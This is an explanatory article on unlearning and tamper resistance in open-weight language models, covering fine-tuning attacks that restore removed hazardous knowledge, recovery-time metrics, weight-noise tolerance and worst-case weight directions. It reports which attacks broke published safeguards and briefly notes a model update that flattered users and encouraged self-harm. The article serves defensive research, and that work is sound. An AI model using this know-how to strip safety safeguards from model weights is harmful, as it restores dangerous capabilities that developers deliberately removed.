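# What tolerance to large weight changes implies for tamper resistance and unlearning

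## What are unlearning and tamper resistance, and why ask how much weight change a model can take?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses some chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Tamper resistance is how much effort someone who can change a model's internals needs to remove a protection from it. Both terms are used mostly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and especially for those that anyone can download. A downloaded model stores the protection in the same numbers as its abilities, and the person who downloaded it can change any of them. Language models often keep working after very large changes to these numbers. It is not obvious whether that tolerance makes the protections stronger or weaker.

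### Weights, loss and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. It takes in text and produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The weights, also called parameters, are the adjustable numbers in that chain, and even a fairly small language model has several billion of them. Training adjusts the weights, and their final values determine what the model computes.

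Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For language models, this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct text, as in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024). A model that gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69 on that token. At a probability of 0.01 the loss is about 4.6, and at a probability of 1 it is zero. The average loss over a dataset is a single number that depends on all the weights. Researchers often picture it as a landscape, where each location is a possible setting of the weights and the height of the ground is the loss.

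Gradient descent is the standard way of walking downhill in this landscape. Write θ for the full list of weights and L(θ) for the loss. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each training step moves the weights a little the other way:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. If it is too small, the weights barely move, and if it is too large, they overshoot and the loss goes up. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model, with a smaller dataset and far fewer steps. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model and choose the data and learning rate.

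### Teaching a model to refuse and teaching it to forget

Developers protect their models mainly through safety fine-tuning, which trains a model to refuse or avoid harmful requests. They show it examples of good refusals or reward the answers that human raters prefer. This changes the model's behaviour, but a model that declines to explain how to make a toxin may still hold the explanation in its weights, and a different prompt or a little more training may bring it out.

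Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself. The developer specifies a forget set, the data whose influence should disappear, and a retain set, the data on which performance should stay the same. Ideally, the resulting model behaves as though it had never seen the forget set. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) accordingly defines exact unlearning as rerunning the original training procedure on the retain set alone. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) points out that this gold standard requires a lot of computation and access to all the training data. Almost all work on language models therefore uses approximate unlearning, which adjusts the trained weights.

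The basic objective has two terms that pull against each other:

minimise over θ:  λ · L_retain(θ) − L_forget(θ)

The first term keeps the loss low on the retain set. The minus sign in front of the second term rewards a high loss on the forget set, so that the model gives low probability to the text it should forget. λ sets how much the retain set counts. *SIMU* (2025) gives the simplest version, known as gradient difference, which weights the two terms equally and uses gradient descent to lower the loss on the retain set and gradient ascent to raise it on the forget set. Since the loss has no upper limit, the second term alone would keep changing the model's weights indefinitely and could ruin the model, so the retain term is needed to limit the damage.

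*TOFU* (2024) tests unlearning with biographies of nonexistent authors, invented by a language model, and 20 questions and answers about each. A model first trains on all the authors and then has to forget some of them. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the model is asked for the full name of a geology author born in Karachi on a given date. Before unlearning, it answers "Hina Ameen". Afterwards, it replies that nobody has mentioned the author's full name. Its answers about the other authors should stay the same.

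The forget set is known exactly for invented authors, but dangerous knowledge may come from thousands of scattered documents, many of them harmless. Researchers usually measure its removal with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The biology part is called WMDP-Bio. The questions test expert knowledge close to the hazardous kind but leave out the hazardous details, so a score is only a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Unlearning aims to bring a model's score down to about 25%, the level of random guessing.

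The unlearning objective depends only on the model's outputs on two sets of data. It doesn't account for how far the new weights are from weights that still have the knowledge, or how easily further training could recover it. This omission matters mainly after the developer releases the weights, because brief further training often restores unlearned knowledge, an effect researchers call relearning.

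### Why open weights change the problem

A company that runs its model on its own servers can add other defences, such as filtering inputs and outputs, having staff watch for misuse, and closing accounts. These defences don't work for an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download and alter. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that a user who runs the model directly can bypass both access rules and controls on inputs and outputs.

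*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), lists 16 unsolved technical problems. They note that users can easily switch off a filter shipped with an open-weight model. Release is also irreversible. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month at the time of the survey.

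The remaining option is to build protection into the weights, which the attacker can change freely. Researchers have studied fine-tuning attacks the most, but an attacker can also delete parts of the network, store its weights at lower precision or merge it with another model. Researchers who build defences often test them against fine-tuning alone. They also tend to ignore attackers who could afford to train a comparable model from scratch and so don't need this one. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make removing them burdensome. The useful question is then how much work it takes to remove a safeguard.

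### Measuring resistance by recovery time

The natural unit of work is the training step. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give a formal definition of what may be called recovery time. Take a released model with weights θ and a fully specified attack A: which weights it trains, on what data, with what optimiser (the exact update rule) and what learning rate. Let L be the attacker's loss, which is low when the removed behaviour is back, and choose a threshold ε. Then

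τ(θ; A) = the smallest number of steps t for which the expected value of L(θₜ) is at most ε

and τ is infinite if the attack never gets there. The expectation averages over the random choices within the attack, such as the order of the data. Against a whole family of attacks, the recovery time is that of the fastest one, since an attacker is free to choose it.

Rosati and colleagues also describe a toy model with two weights, a and b, which takes an input x that is either 1 or −1 and outputs a·b·x. The right answer is x, so the model has the knowledge whenever ab = 1. Setting the weights (a, b) to (0, 1) or (0, 0) removes the knowledge completely, because the output is then always zero. The attacker tries to restore it by gradient descent on the loss ½(ab − 1)², whose slope is (ab − 1)b in the direction of a and (ab − 1)a in the direction of b. At (0, 1) the slopes are −1 and 0, so one step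 with a learning rate of 1 leads to (1, 1), where the loss is zero and the knowledge is back. At (0, 0) both slopes are zero, so gradient descent never moves. The recovery time is therefore one step from (0, 1) and infinite from (0, 0), even though the two models give identical outputs. The infinite recovery time holds only for this attack, since a small random change to both weights would usually be enough to get gradient descent moving again.

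The definition also needs to limit how much usefulness a model can lose, whether to a developer's protections or to an attacker's changes. Overwriting a model's weights with noise would protect it perfectly, as Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) observe in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, but would also make it useless. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, found that attacks with no such limit can produce models that look harmful on tests of compliance but have lost much of the ability that would make their answers dangerous. They therefore count only attacks that lower the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by at most 10%. At least one attack within that limit succeeded against each of the 21 open-weight models they tested.

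### Why a bare claim of resistance is empty

Makers of safes dealt with this problem long ago. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) cites the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe will hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools. The rating specifies the attacker, the tools and the time, without which no test could show that a safe is secure.

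With language models, changing a single detail of an attack can change whether a safeguard appears to work. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), Rosati, Zeng and colleagues attacked ten existing protections at several learning rates, and counted an attack as successful once accuracy on WMDP-Bio passed 60%. One of the ten was TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues had built to resist fine-tuning. At a learning rate of 0.000001, the accuracy of the model with TAR rose only from 29% to 31% after 510 steps. At 0.00001, it passed 60% after about 66 steps. Someone who had tried only the lower rate could have reported in good faith that the safeguard held. The result can also depend on chance. Qi and colleagues broke two published defences just by repeating the original attacks with different random seeds.

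Studies also fix the terms of the contest differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

| Study | Attacks | Budget | Measure of success | Limit on lost usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues | Up to 26 fine-tuning set-ups | Hundreds of steps | Average error on WMDP after the attacks | General ability of the protected model before any attack |
| Rosati and colleagues, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* | Fine-tuning at five learning rates | About 510 steps | WMDP-Bio accuracy above 60% | Error measure on ordinary text (perplexity) must not double |
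| Hossain and colleagues | Nine kinds of tampering | 40 trials of settings per attack and model | Highest harmfulness score found | At most a 10% drop on MMLU-Pro |

Casper and colleagues report that developers of defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but the most that outside testers had confirmed was resistance to several hundred steps. The number of steps is also an imperfect measure of how difficult an attack is. By the survey's estimate, even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and obtaining suitable training data may or may not be harder than running them.

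### Two opposite inferences from tolerance

Every attack on the weights changes θ into θ + δ, where δ is a perturbation with a direction and a measurable size. A model tolerates weight change if its general abilities survive many perturbations, including large ones. A basin is a region of weights where a given ability stays nearly constant. The released weights lie in two basins, one where the model stays useful and one where the safeguard still works. The attacker has to find, within the budget, a perturbation that leaves the safeguard's basin but stays inside the basin of usefulness.

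Tolerance to large weight changes is reassuring in one respect, because it suggests that safeguards may be durable too. The safeguard is stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and arithmetic, and much the same kind of training put it there. If those abilities survive heavy damage, the model presumably stores them with a lot of redundancy, and there is no obvious reason why refusal should be different. The safeguard would then tolerate about as much weight change as the abilities do, and an attacker who changed the weights enough to remove it would destroy those abilities too. At least one defence rests on a related hope. Tamirisa and colleagues describe a method by Huang and colleagues that trains a model under artificial disturbance, so that its internal representations of text shift less when something perturbs them.

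The opposite inference is that tolerance helps the attacker. In a fragile model, any change big enough to remove the safeguard would probably ruin the model's other abilities. In a tolerant model, the attacker can make large, imprecise changes and still have a model that works. Tolerance may also make the attack faster. In a flat part of the loss landscape, nearby weights give almost the same loss, so gradient descent can take larger steps without overshooting than it can in a sharp part, where the loss changes quickly. For this reason Rosati and colleagues, in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, doubt that simply flattening the landscape would protect a model, although they leave open that a more selective flattening might help.

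Both inferences have gaps. The reassuring one generalizes from accidental damage to deliberate change, but an attacker does not pick directions at random. It also assumes that the safeguard is as redundant as the rest of the model, even though safety fine-tuning is a brief addition at the end of a very long training run. The pessimistic one establishes that the weights can change a lot without ruining the model, but not that this range includes a model without the safeguard, or that gradient descent will find it quickly. A loss landscape that is flat for ordinary text also need not be flat for the attacker's loss, which comes from different data. Which inference holds depends on how far the safeguard's basin extends, compared with the basin of usefulness, in the directions an attacker would choose. A test that adds random noise and then checks only general ability does not measure how far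 the safeguard's basin extends in those directions.

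## How far can a language model's weights be changed before it stops working?

The basin of usefulness is the easier of the two basins to measure. Researchers change a working model's weights, run standard tests and record how far the scores fall. The results vary a great deal with the kind of change, the test and even how researchers measure the size of the change.

### Measuring the size of a change

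The most common measure is total distance, the straight-line distance between the old weights and the new ones. If Δθ₁ to Δθ_d are the changes to a model's d weights, then

‖Δθ‖ = √(Δθ₁² + Δθ₂² + … + Δθ_d²)

Tiny changes to billions of weights add up to a large distance. Adding random noise with standard deviation σ to each of a model's d weights moves the model a distance of about σ√d. For 7 billion weights and σ = 0.003, that distance is about 251, although fewer than one weight in a thousand moves by more than 0.01.

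A language model stores most of its weights in large tables called matrices. Each layer, one of the few dozen stages that text passes through in turn, has several. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), a study of Earth-observation models, defines the relative change of a matrix W as the size of the change divided by the size of the matrix, ρ = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖, so ρ = 0.01 means a 1% change.

The rank of a weight change is the number of independent directions along which it can shift a matrix's output, from one for a rank-1 change to all of them for a full-rank change. Since a full-rank change may still be concentrated in a few directions, researchers often report the stable rank, which is ‖ΔW‖² divided by the square of the largest factor by which ΔW can stretch any input. The stable rank is close to 1 if one direction dominates. One can also count the share of weights, or of layers, that a change affects.

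These measures can give different results for the same change. Suppose the weights of a matrix follow a bell curve centred on zero, and someone sets the half closest to zero to exactly zero. This changes 50% of the weights, but the relative size of the change is only about 27%, because small weights contribute little to the total. Zeroing a random half gives a relative size of about 71%. Counting changed weights also requires a threshold for what counts as a change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, yet the changes were of full rank. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counted a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix, and found no changed weights in either of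 the two reinforcement learning runs it measured.

### How far fine-tuning moves a model

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared how far training moves a model's weights with how much random noise can be added to them before the model stops working. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion weights, and took noise with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.003 as its limit.

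| Change | Total distance |
|---|---|
| Brief fine-tuning on a set of harmful requests | 0.071 |
| Fine-tuning on general instructions, learning rate 0.000003 | 0.25 |
| The same, learning rate 0.00001 | 3.14 |
| Between the base model and the chat version | 25.98 |
| From the chat version to one that handles very long texts | 152.06 |
| Random noise at the limit | 250.99 |
| From Qwen2.5-Math-7B to a version trained on DeepSeek's outputs | 358.99 |
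| Between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,820.83 |

Fine-tuning on a small dataset moves the weights little more than 1% of the tolerated distance, and turning the base model into a chat assistant moved them about a tenth of it. Chen and colleagues conclude that all common fine-tuning stays inside the basin, but in their own figures the version trained on DeepSeek's outputs ended up 359 from its starting point, which is beyond the noise limit. That version is widely used. Noise of that size would have damaged the model, but this change didn't because training chose its direction.

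How far the weights move is also a poor measure of how much a model has learned. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that follows gradients, and with evolution strategies, which don't use gradients. Each step of evolution strategies tries 30 random changes to the weights, scores the resulting models and moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, GRPO reached 74.5% accuracy at a distance of 1, and evolution strategies reached 75.1% at a distance of 87.

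Nearly all of the extra distance comes from random drift. With step size α and N trial changes per step, a random walk through d weights has an expected squared distance from its starting point of α²Td/N after T steps. Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075 and N = 30 on a model with about 4 billion weights. After four tasks of 100 steps each, the formula gives a distance of √30,000, or about 173, and they measured 173.00.

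After the four tasks, the model trained with evolution strategies had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while GRPO had raised the score slightly. On a test of following instructions, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that evolution strategies moved the weights 1,000 times as far as GRPO did and steadily eroded earlier skills, which it attributes to the size and density of the changes. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reviews both results and concludes that nobody has yet shown that the distance the weights move is a general predictor of forgetting.

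### Random noise, in software and in hardware

Chen and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to Qwen2.5-7B and repeated four tests. The model's safety score stayed perfect up to σ = 0.001, and its mathematics and general knowledge scores did not change up to 0.0015. Its coding score declined slowly from 0.88 without noise to 0.80 at σ = 0.003 and 0.74 at 0.004, then collapsed to 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. The limit of 0.003 is therefore generous, since the coding score has already fallen by about a tenth at that point. Larger models tolerated more noise. The basin of the 32-billion-weight version was nearly twice as wide, while the 0.5-billion-weight version hardly had one. These figures are for random directions, and the same models fail almost immediately along the worst directions.

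Analogue chips produce noise of this kind by accident. They store weights as physical quantities such as electrical conductance and do the arithmetic inside the memory, which saves energy but makes every weight slightly wrong. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) model the error as noise proportional to each weight, so the noise level equals the relative change ρ. At a noise level of 0.15, Llama-3-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 0.748 to 0.512. The loss stayed within 2% only up to a noise level of 0.03.

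Fine-tuning comes much closer to the limit when changes are measured relative to the size of the weights than it does in the table of distances. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared two models before and after training, using a ratio that is about half the average relative change. Its figures imply that reinforcement learning changed the weights by about 0.3% of their size. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, changed them by 0.7% in one model and 1.9% in the other. These models are not Llama-3-8B, and training changes weights differently from noise, but 1.9% is not far below 3%.

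Tolerance also depends on how a model generates text. Llama-3-8B produces one token after another and cannot revise them, so if the noise causes a wrong token, the error affects everything after it. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion model, which starts from masked text and fills in the most predictable positions first. At the same noise level, its score fell only from 0.702 to 0.628, which left it ahead of Llama-3-8B. Feng and colleagues tested this explanation on a small diffusion model by forcing it to settle a token early. When they forced the choice at the start, 83.5% of the later text was mismatched, compared with 26.5% when they waited eight rounds.

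### Deleted layers, pruned weights and rounding

Deleting whole layers is a much larger change. If the layers are about equal in size, removing a quarter of them is a relative change of √0.25, or 50%. Models can still work after this because each layer adds its result to a running total passed to the next layer, so when one layer is removed, the others still receive much the same input as before.

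Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, deleted a quarter of the layers from models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They removed either the last layers or those that altered their input least, then fine-tuned the pruned models on answers written by the original ones. Llama-3.1-8B recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63.4% on tasks where it had to write out a solution. Fine-tuning all its weights on GSM8K's own training problems raised its GSM8K score from 0.9% to 51.5%, still far below the original model's 79.3%. Mistral-7B recovered to only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% before pruning. Even much longer training may not close the gap. A published Llama model that lost half its layers and then trained on about 94 billion tokens retained 49% of the original GSM8K performance.

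*When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports an even sharper contrast from removing layers of Qwen3-8B. The model's MMLU score declined gradually, but its score on AIME24, a set of competition problems that take thousands of tokens of reasoning, collapsed after one layer was removed and was close to zero once 10% were removed.

Small errors compound over long answers. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.99 completes five steps correctly about 95% of the time, but 500 steps less than 1% of the time. Compounding cannot be the whole explanation, because Shrestha and colleagues also tested sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Deleting certain layers near the middle of Llama lowered accuracy on these sums too, so the deletion had damaged the model's ability to do arithmetic. Many earlier studies of layer deletion relied on multiple-choice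 tests, so they probably overstated how much of a model's ability survives.

Pruning individual weights and rounding them are gentler changes that leave every layer in place. Pruning sets weights to zero, usually the smallest first, so many can be removed with only a modest relative change. Rounding stores each weight less precisely. Four bits allow only 16 values. If these are evenly spaced over three standard deviations on either side of zero, the typical error is about 12% of a standard deviation, compared with about 0.7% for eight bits. Practical methods reduce the error by fitting the values to small blocks of weights. Shrestha and colleagues did most of their repair work with one such method, QLoRA, which rounds the model's weights to four bits and trains a small addition on top. It recovered about as much performance as methods that did not round. This is only indirect evidence that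 models tolerate rounding, since the training may have made up for some of the error.

### Random changes that improve a model

Random noise can even make a model better at a task. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 500 copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models, added noise with σ = 0.005 to every weight, and tested the copies. For the model with 0.5 billion weights, none of the copies matched or beat the original on GSM8K, and 8% did on Countdown. For the model with 32 billion weights, 64% did on GSM8K and 60% on Countdown.

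Gan and Isola describe large models as surrounded by a thicket of specialists. Across seven tasks, including coding, story writing and chemistry, a random change to the weights that helped with one task often hurt another. They made up to 5,000 copies of a model with noise added to the weights, kept the 50 that did best on 200 training examples, and chose each answer by a vote among them. This mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning for the same amount of computation. Much of the gain was superficial, though. A 3-billion-weight model scored 86.7% on GSM8K, of which 19.0 points came from putting answers into the required format and 12.3 from solving problems that the original model had got wrong.

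Part of the rise with model size may occur only because larger models tolerate more noise, since a model broken by noise can't improve. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B lost about half its coding score at σ = 0.005, while the 32-billion-weight version had a basin nearly twice as wide. Varied training also seems to matter. Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves and found a thicket around it only if it had learned from several types of curve. A network trained only on straight lines already predicted them almost perfectly, and an untrained network had no good solutions nearby.

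In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (October 2026) replied that these gains do not require experts hidden among the nearby weights. They first reproduced the effect with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, whose Countdown score rose from 66.6% to 90.8%. Adding noise to just one component of the first layer gave at least 85% of that gain. They then changed only the logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token. Each copy of the model received its own fixed, random bonus or penalty for every token in the vocabulary. With the same selection and voting, this raised the score on a set of harder mathematics problems from 63.3% to 81.3%, while noise in the weights raised it to 74.7%. In a wider comparison over 28 pairs of model and task, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22, and each scored significantly higher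 on three.

The reply by Dufour and colleagues explains the gains from voting better than it explains the thicket itself. They argue that a small change to the weights acts mainly by shifting the logits. At σ = 0.001, the level they used, a simple linear estimate of that shift predicted 89.7% of the changes in the top-ranked token, but it predicted only 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. Gan and Isola had measured their thickets between those last two levels, at 0.005. The reply's language experiments also stop at 7 billion weights, and it does not rule out useful structure near the original weights. Either way, Gan and Isola's finding that most noisy copies of the largest model did at least as well as the unmodified model on both tasks is still evidence of tolerance.

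Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer a reason why improvements should be so easy to find. They studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and adds a low-rank change ΔW to each matrix. Let z(x) be what a matrix receives when the model reads input x, and μ the average of z(x) over many inputs. The effect of fine-tuning then splits into two parts:

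ΔW z(x) = ΔW μ + ΔW (z(x) − μ)

The first part is a constant shift, identical for every input, and the second varies from input to input. Over 18 models and 17 tasks, the constant shift alone kept 85% of the gain from fine-tuning. Removing it still left 61% of the gain, and two other ways of removing it left more. Gröger and colleagues also trained a single constant shift per layer from scratch. This reached an average accuracy of 0.746, against 0.745 for LoRA and 0.620 for the original models. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, it required training about 40,000 numbers, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA.

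They conclude that fine-tuning mostly draws on abilities the model already has. The constant shift kept the smallest share of the gain, 74%, when the model had to learn an arbitrary cipher or word table that its earlier training could not have contained.

On this account, random noise succeeds when it produces a suitable shift, which should be more likely if many shifts would work. Gröger and colleagues tested this prediction on nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language. They measured how far they could rescale or rotate each trained shift before it lost half its effect, then searched for improvements by adding random noise to the weights. The search found no improvements in the quarter of cases where the trained shift tolerated the least change, and succeeded in 17% of cases in the quarter where it tolerated the most. Tolerance and success were moderately correlated, with a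 rank correlation of 0.43 in the eight models where the search found any improvements.

### What a steady score leaves out

In most of these studies, a model counts as working if its test scores hold. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the right option can drop from 0.9 to 0.4 without changing the score, as long as it stays above the others. When Chen and colleagues plotted probabilities instead of right and wrong answers, the flat floor of the basin disappeared and performance changed smoothly with the noise. Even where the scores were flat, noise often changed the wording of the model's answers while the final result stayed correct.

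A model's score can also hold steady or rise while its other behaviour changes. When Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics, evolution strategies changed its output probabilities on chemistry questions about 30 times as much as GRPO did, yet its chemistry accuracy rose from 64% to 69%. When Shrestha and colleagues removed one late layer from Mistral-7B, its test scores did not fall, but it rambled on after giving a valid answer. Dufour and colleagues raised a model's score for classifying chemical reactions from 28.6% to 42.7% with their random changes to the logits, and found that the model was naming the most common class more often.

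A model can also lose a safeguard while its general benchmark scores barely change. For instance, rounding its weights to four bits can bring back knowledge that unlearning had suppressed.

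## Does surviving random changes mean surviving chosen ones?

Surviving random changes to the weights is weak evidence that a model will survive chosen ones. A model with millions of weights can tolerate large changes in almost every direction and still fail after a small change in one particular direction, which random noise will almost never match. This can happen because the loss may curve much more sharply in some directions than in others.

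### What a random change costs and what the worst one costs

Suppose training has reached a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero. A small change δ to the weights then raises the loss by approximately

L(θ + δ) − L(θ) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the loss, with one row and one column for each of the d weights. It has d perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, and each has its own curvature, called an eigenvalue. Write λ₁ to λ_d for the curvatures, and c₁² to c_d² for the shares of the change's squared length that fall along each direction. The shares add up to 1, and a change of length r raises the loss by about

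(r²/2) · (c₁²λ₁ + c₂²λ₂ + … + c_d²λ_d)

A random change is equally likely to point in any direction, so each direction's share of the squared length is 1/d on average. The expected rise in loss is therefore r² tr(H)/(2d), where the trace tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures. The worst change lies entirely along the direction with the largest curvature, λmax, and raises the loss by r²λmax/2. Wen, Ma and Li (2022) give both formulas in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, a study of a training method designed to find flat minima. The ratio of the worst rise to the expected random rise is λmax divided by the average curvature.

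Suppose a network has a million weights, and ten of its curvatures are 100 while the other 999,990 are 0.0001. The trace is about 1,000 + 100 = 1,100, so the average curvature is 0.0011. For a change of length r = 0.1, r²/2 is 0.005. A random change of that length raises the loss by about 0.005 × 0.0011 = 0.0000055, and the worst one raises it by 0.005 × 100 = 0.5, about 90,000 times as much. In a language model, a rise of 0.5 typically lowers the probability of the correct token by about 40%. A random change would have to be about 300 times as long to do the same damage, if the approximation still held at that length.

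Repeating the random test many times would not help. On average, only 0.001% of a random change's squared length falls along the ten sharp directions. That share would have to reach 1% for the change to cause even 1% of the worst-case damage, and the chance of that is less than one in 10²⁰⁰⁰.

Random tests also can't distinguish this network from one whose curvature is 0.0011 in every direction. The expected cost of a random change is the same, but the evenly curved network has no bad direction at all. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) notes that researchers have used both the largest eigenvalue and the trace to study how well networks generalize, although one describes the worst case and the other the average. Calling a model's position "flat" therefore means little without saying which is meant. (Both numbers also depend on how the weights are scaled,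 so an exact rewriting of the model can change them.)

### Curvature in trained networks

Real networks have very uneven curvature. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, describes a persistent pattern of a large bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few isolated outliers. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports that the eight largest curvatures in a ten-class classifier ranged from 828.6 down to 20.5, while the median of the bulk was 0.0134. The sharpest direction was therefore about 62,000 times as curved as a typical one.

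*Geometric algorithms for predicting resilience and recovering damage in neural networks* (2020) found that trained image classifiers were typically robust to small random changes to their weights but could lose much of their accuracy to small chosen ones. Such chosen changes cut VGG-11's accuracy from 91% to 13% on a standard set of small photographs, and a simpler network's from 98% to 70% on handwritten digits.

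Large language models are harder to measure, because the Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to write down. But comparing the gradients at two nearby points gives the Hessian's effect on any single direction. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, used this method on models with up to about 120 billion weights. The small model Pythia-160M showed clear outliers on text like its training data. OpenAI's 120-billion-weight open model had very large negative curvatures on a set of Wikipedia articles, so the loss falls in some directions and the model was not at a minimum for that text. Granziol and Juarev call this result only indicative, because they don't know what data OpenAI trained the model on.

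The derivation above assumed a minimum, but the gap between random and chosen changes also exists away from one, where the gradient g matters as well. A change of length r along the gradient raises the loss by about r‖g‖, while a random change of the same length typically raises or lowers it by only about r‖g‖/√d. With 7 billion weights, √d is about 84,000.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) that the same factor applies to how far an input, such as a photograph, must move before a classifier changes its label. If the boundary between two labels is nearly flat, a move in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the shortest move that changes the label. If someone can choose the direction, but only within a random set of m of the d dimensions, the required length falls to about √(d/m) times the shortest. Someone who controls a random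 1% of the dimensions can therefore change the label with a move about ten times the minimum length.

These proofs concern inputs, and their geometry carries over to weights only if the boundary between working and broken models is also nearly flat, which is an assumption. If it does carry over, detecting such weaknesses by randomly changing the weights may take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension, as *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) argues for inputs.

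Training moves the weights in directions that are neither random nor the sharpest. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) show that the curvature along a step of gradient descent is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the gradient lies along each eigenvector. It equals the largest eigenvalue, λmax, only if the gradient points along the sharpest direction. They estimate this curvature by trying longer and longer steps until the loss rises, which usually takes five or six evaluations of the model.

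The same method can measure how training one ability affects another. Kalra and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on mathematics and tested how large each step could be before its loss on the original training data rose. Mixing more of the original data into the fine-tuning allowed larger steps, so the choice of data affects how soon a model's other abilities suffer. The model did better on the GSM8K mathematics problems when it left the original basin, and better on the general questions of MMLU when it stayed inside.

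### A basin in most directions and a cliff in one

Chen and colleagues compared random and worst-case directions in Llama, Qwen and Mistral language models with about 8 billion weights each. They used the same four tests as before, measuring safety by whether the model refused harmful requests. Along random directions they found the basins described earlier, which widen with model size. Three models that also process images had similar basins.

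To find a worst direction, they started with a change to the weights and adjusted it step by step to increase the loss, each time rescaling it to the length of typical random noise. They then moved the model's weights in that direction by increasing amounts. Every ability of every model collapsed at the smallest amount they tried, so all the curves in their plots coincide.

This shows that there is a cliff but not exactly where it is. The smallest random noise tested was 0.0005 per weight, a total distance of about 44 for Qwen2.5-7B. If the worst-case tests used the same steps, the cliff could be anywhere below 44. That is well inside the random basin, but it may be far beyond what brief fine-tuning covers.

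Chen and colleagues also tested whether a few random directions can represent all the others. They counted the random directions along which the safety score did not drop at all, then used the Clopper-Pearson method to turn that count into a cautious estimate of the true proportion. With 100,000 samples, they concluded with 99% confidence that Qwen2.5-7B's safety score stays perfect in more than 90% of directions.

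The paper gives the noise level for this result as 0.01 per weight, which is hard to reconcile with its own table of scores, where safety stays perfect only up to 0.001. Elsewhere it uses 0.003 and 0.03 for what seems to be the same test. The method is sound and works for any number of weights, but it estimates only the share of directions that are safe. An attacker needs only one bad direction, and as many as one in 19,000 could still have been bad even if all 100,000 samples had succeeded.

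The gap between average and worst directions may also explain two findings about training that seem to conflict. Kalra and colleagues found that the loss curves more sharply around language models with up to 7 billion weights as training goes on. Chen and colleagues trained a small model with 127 million weights and found that its basin widened throughout. The models differ, but both trends could occur in the same model. Kalra and colleagues measured curvature along the direction of training, and the sharpest directions can dominate that measure. Chen and colleagues used random directions, which mostly miss the sharpest ones.

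### A guarantee that is valid but very weak

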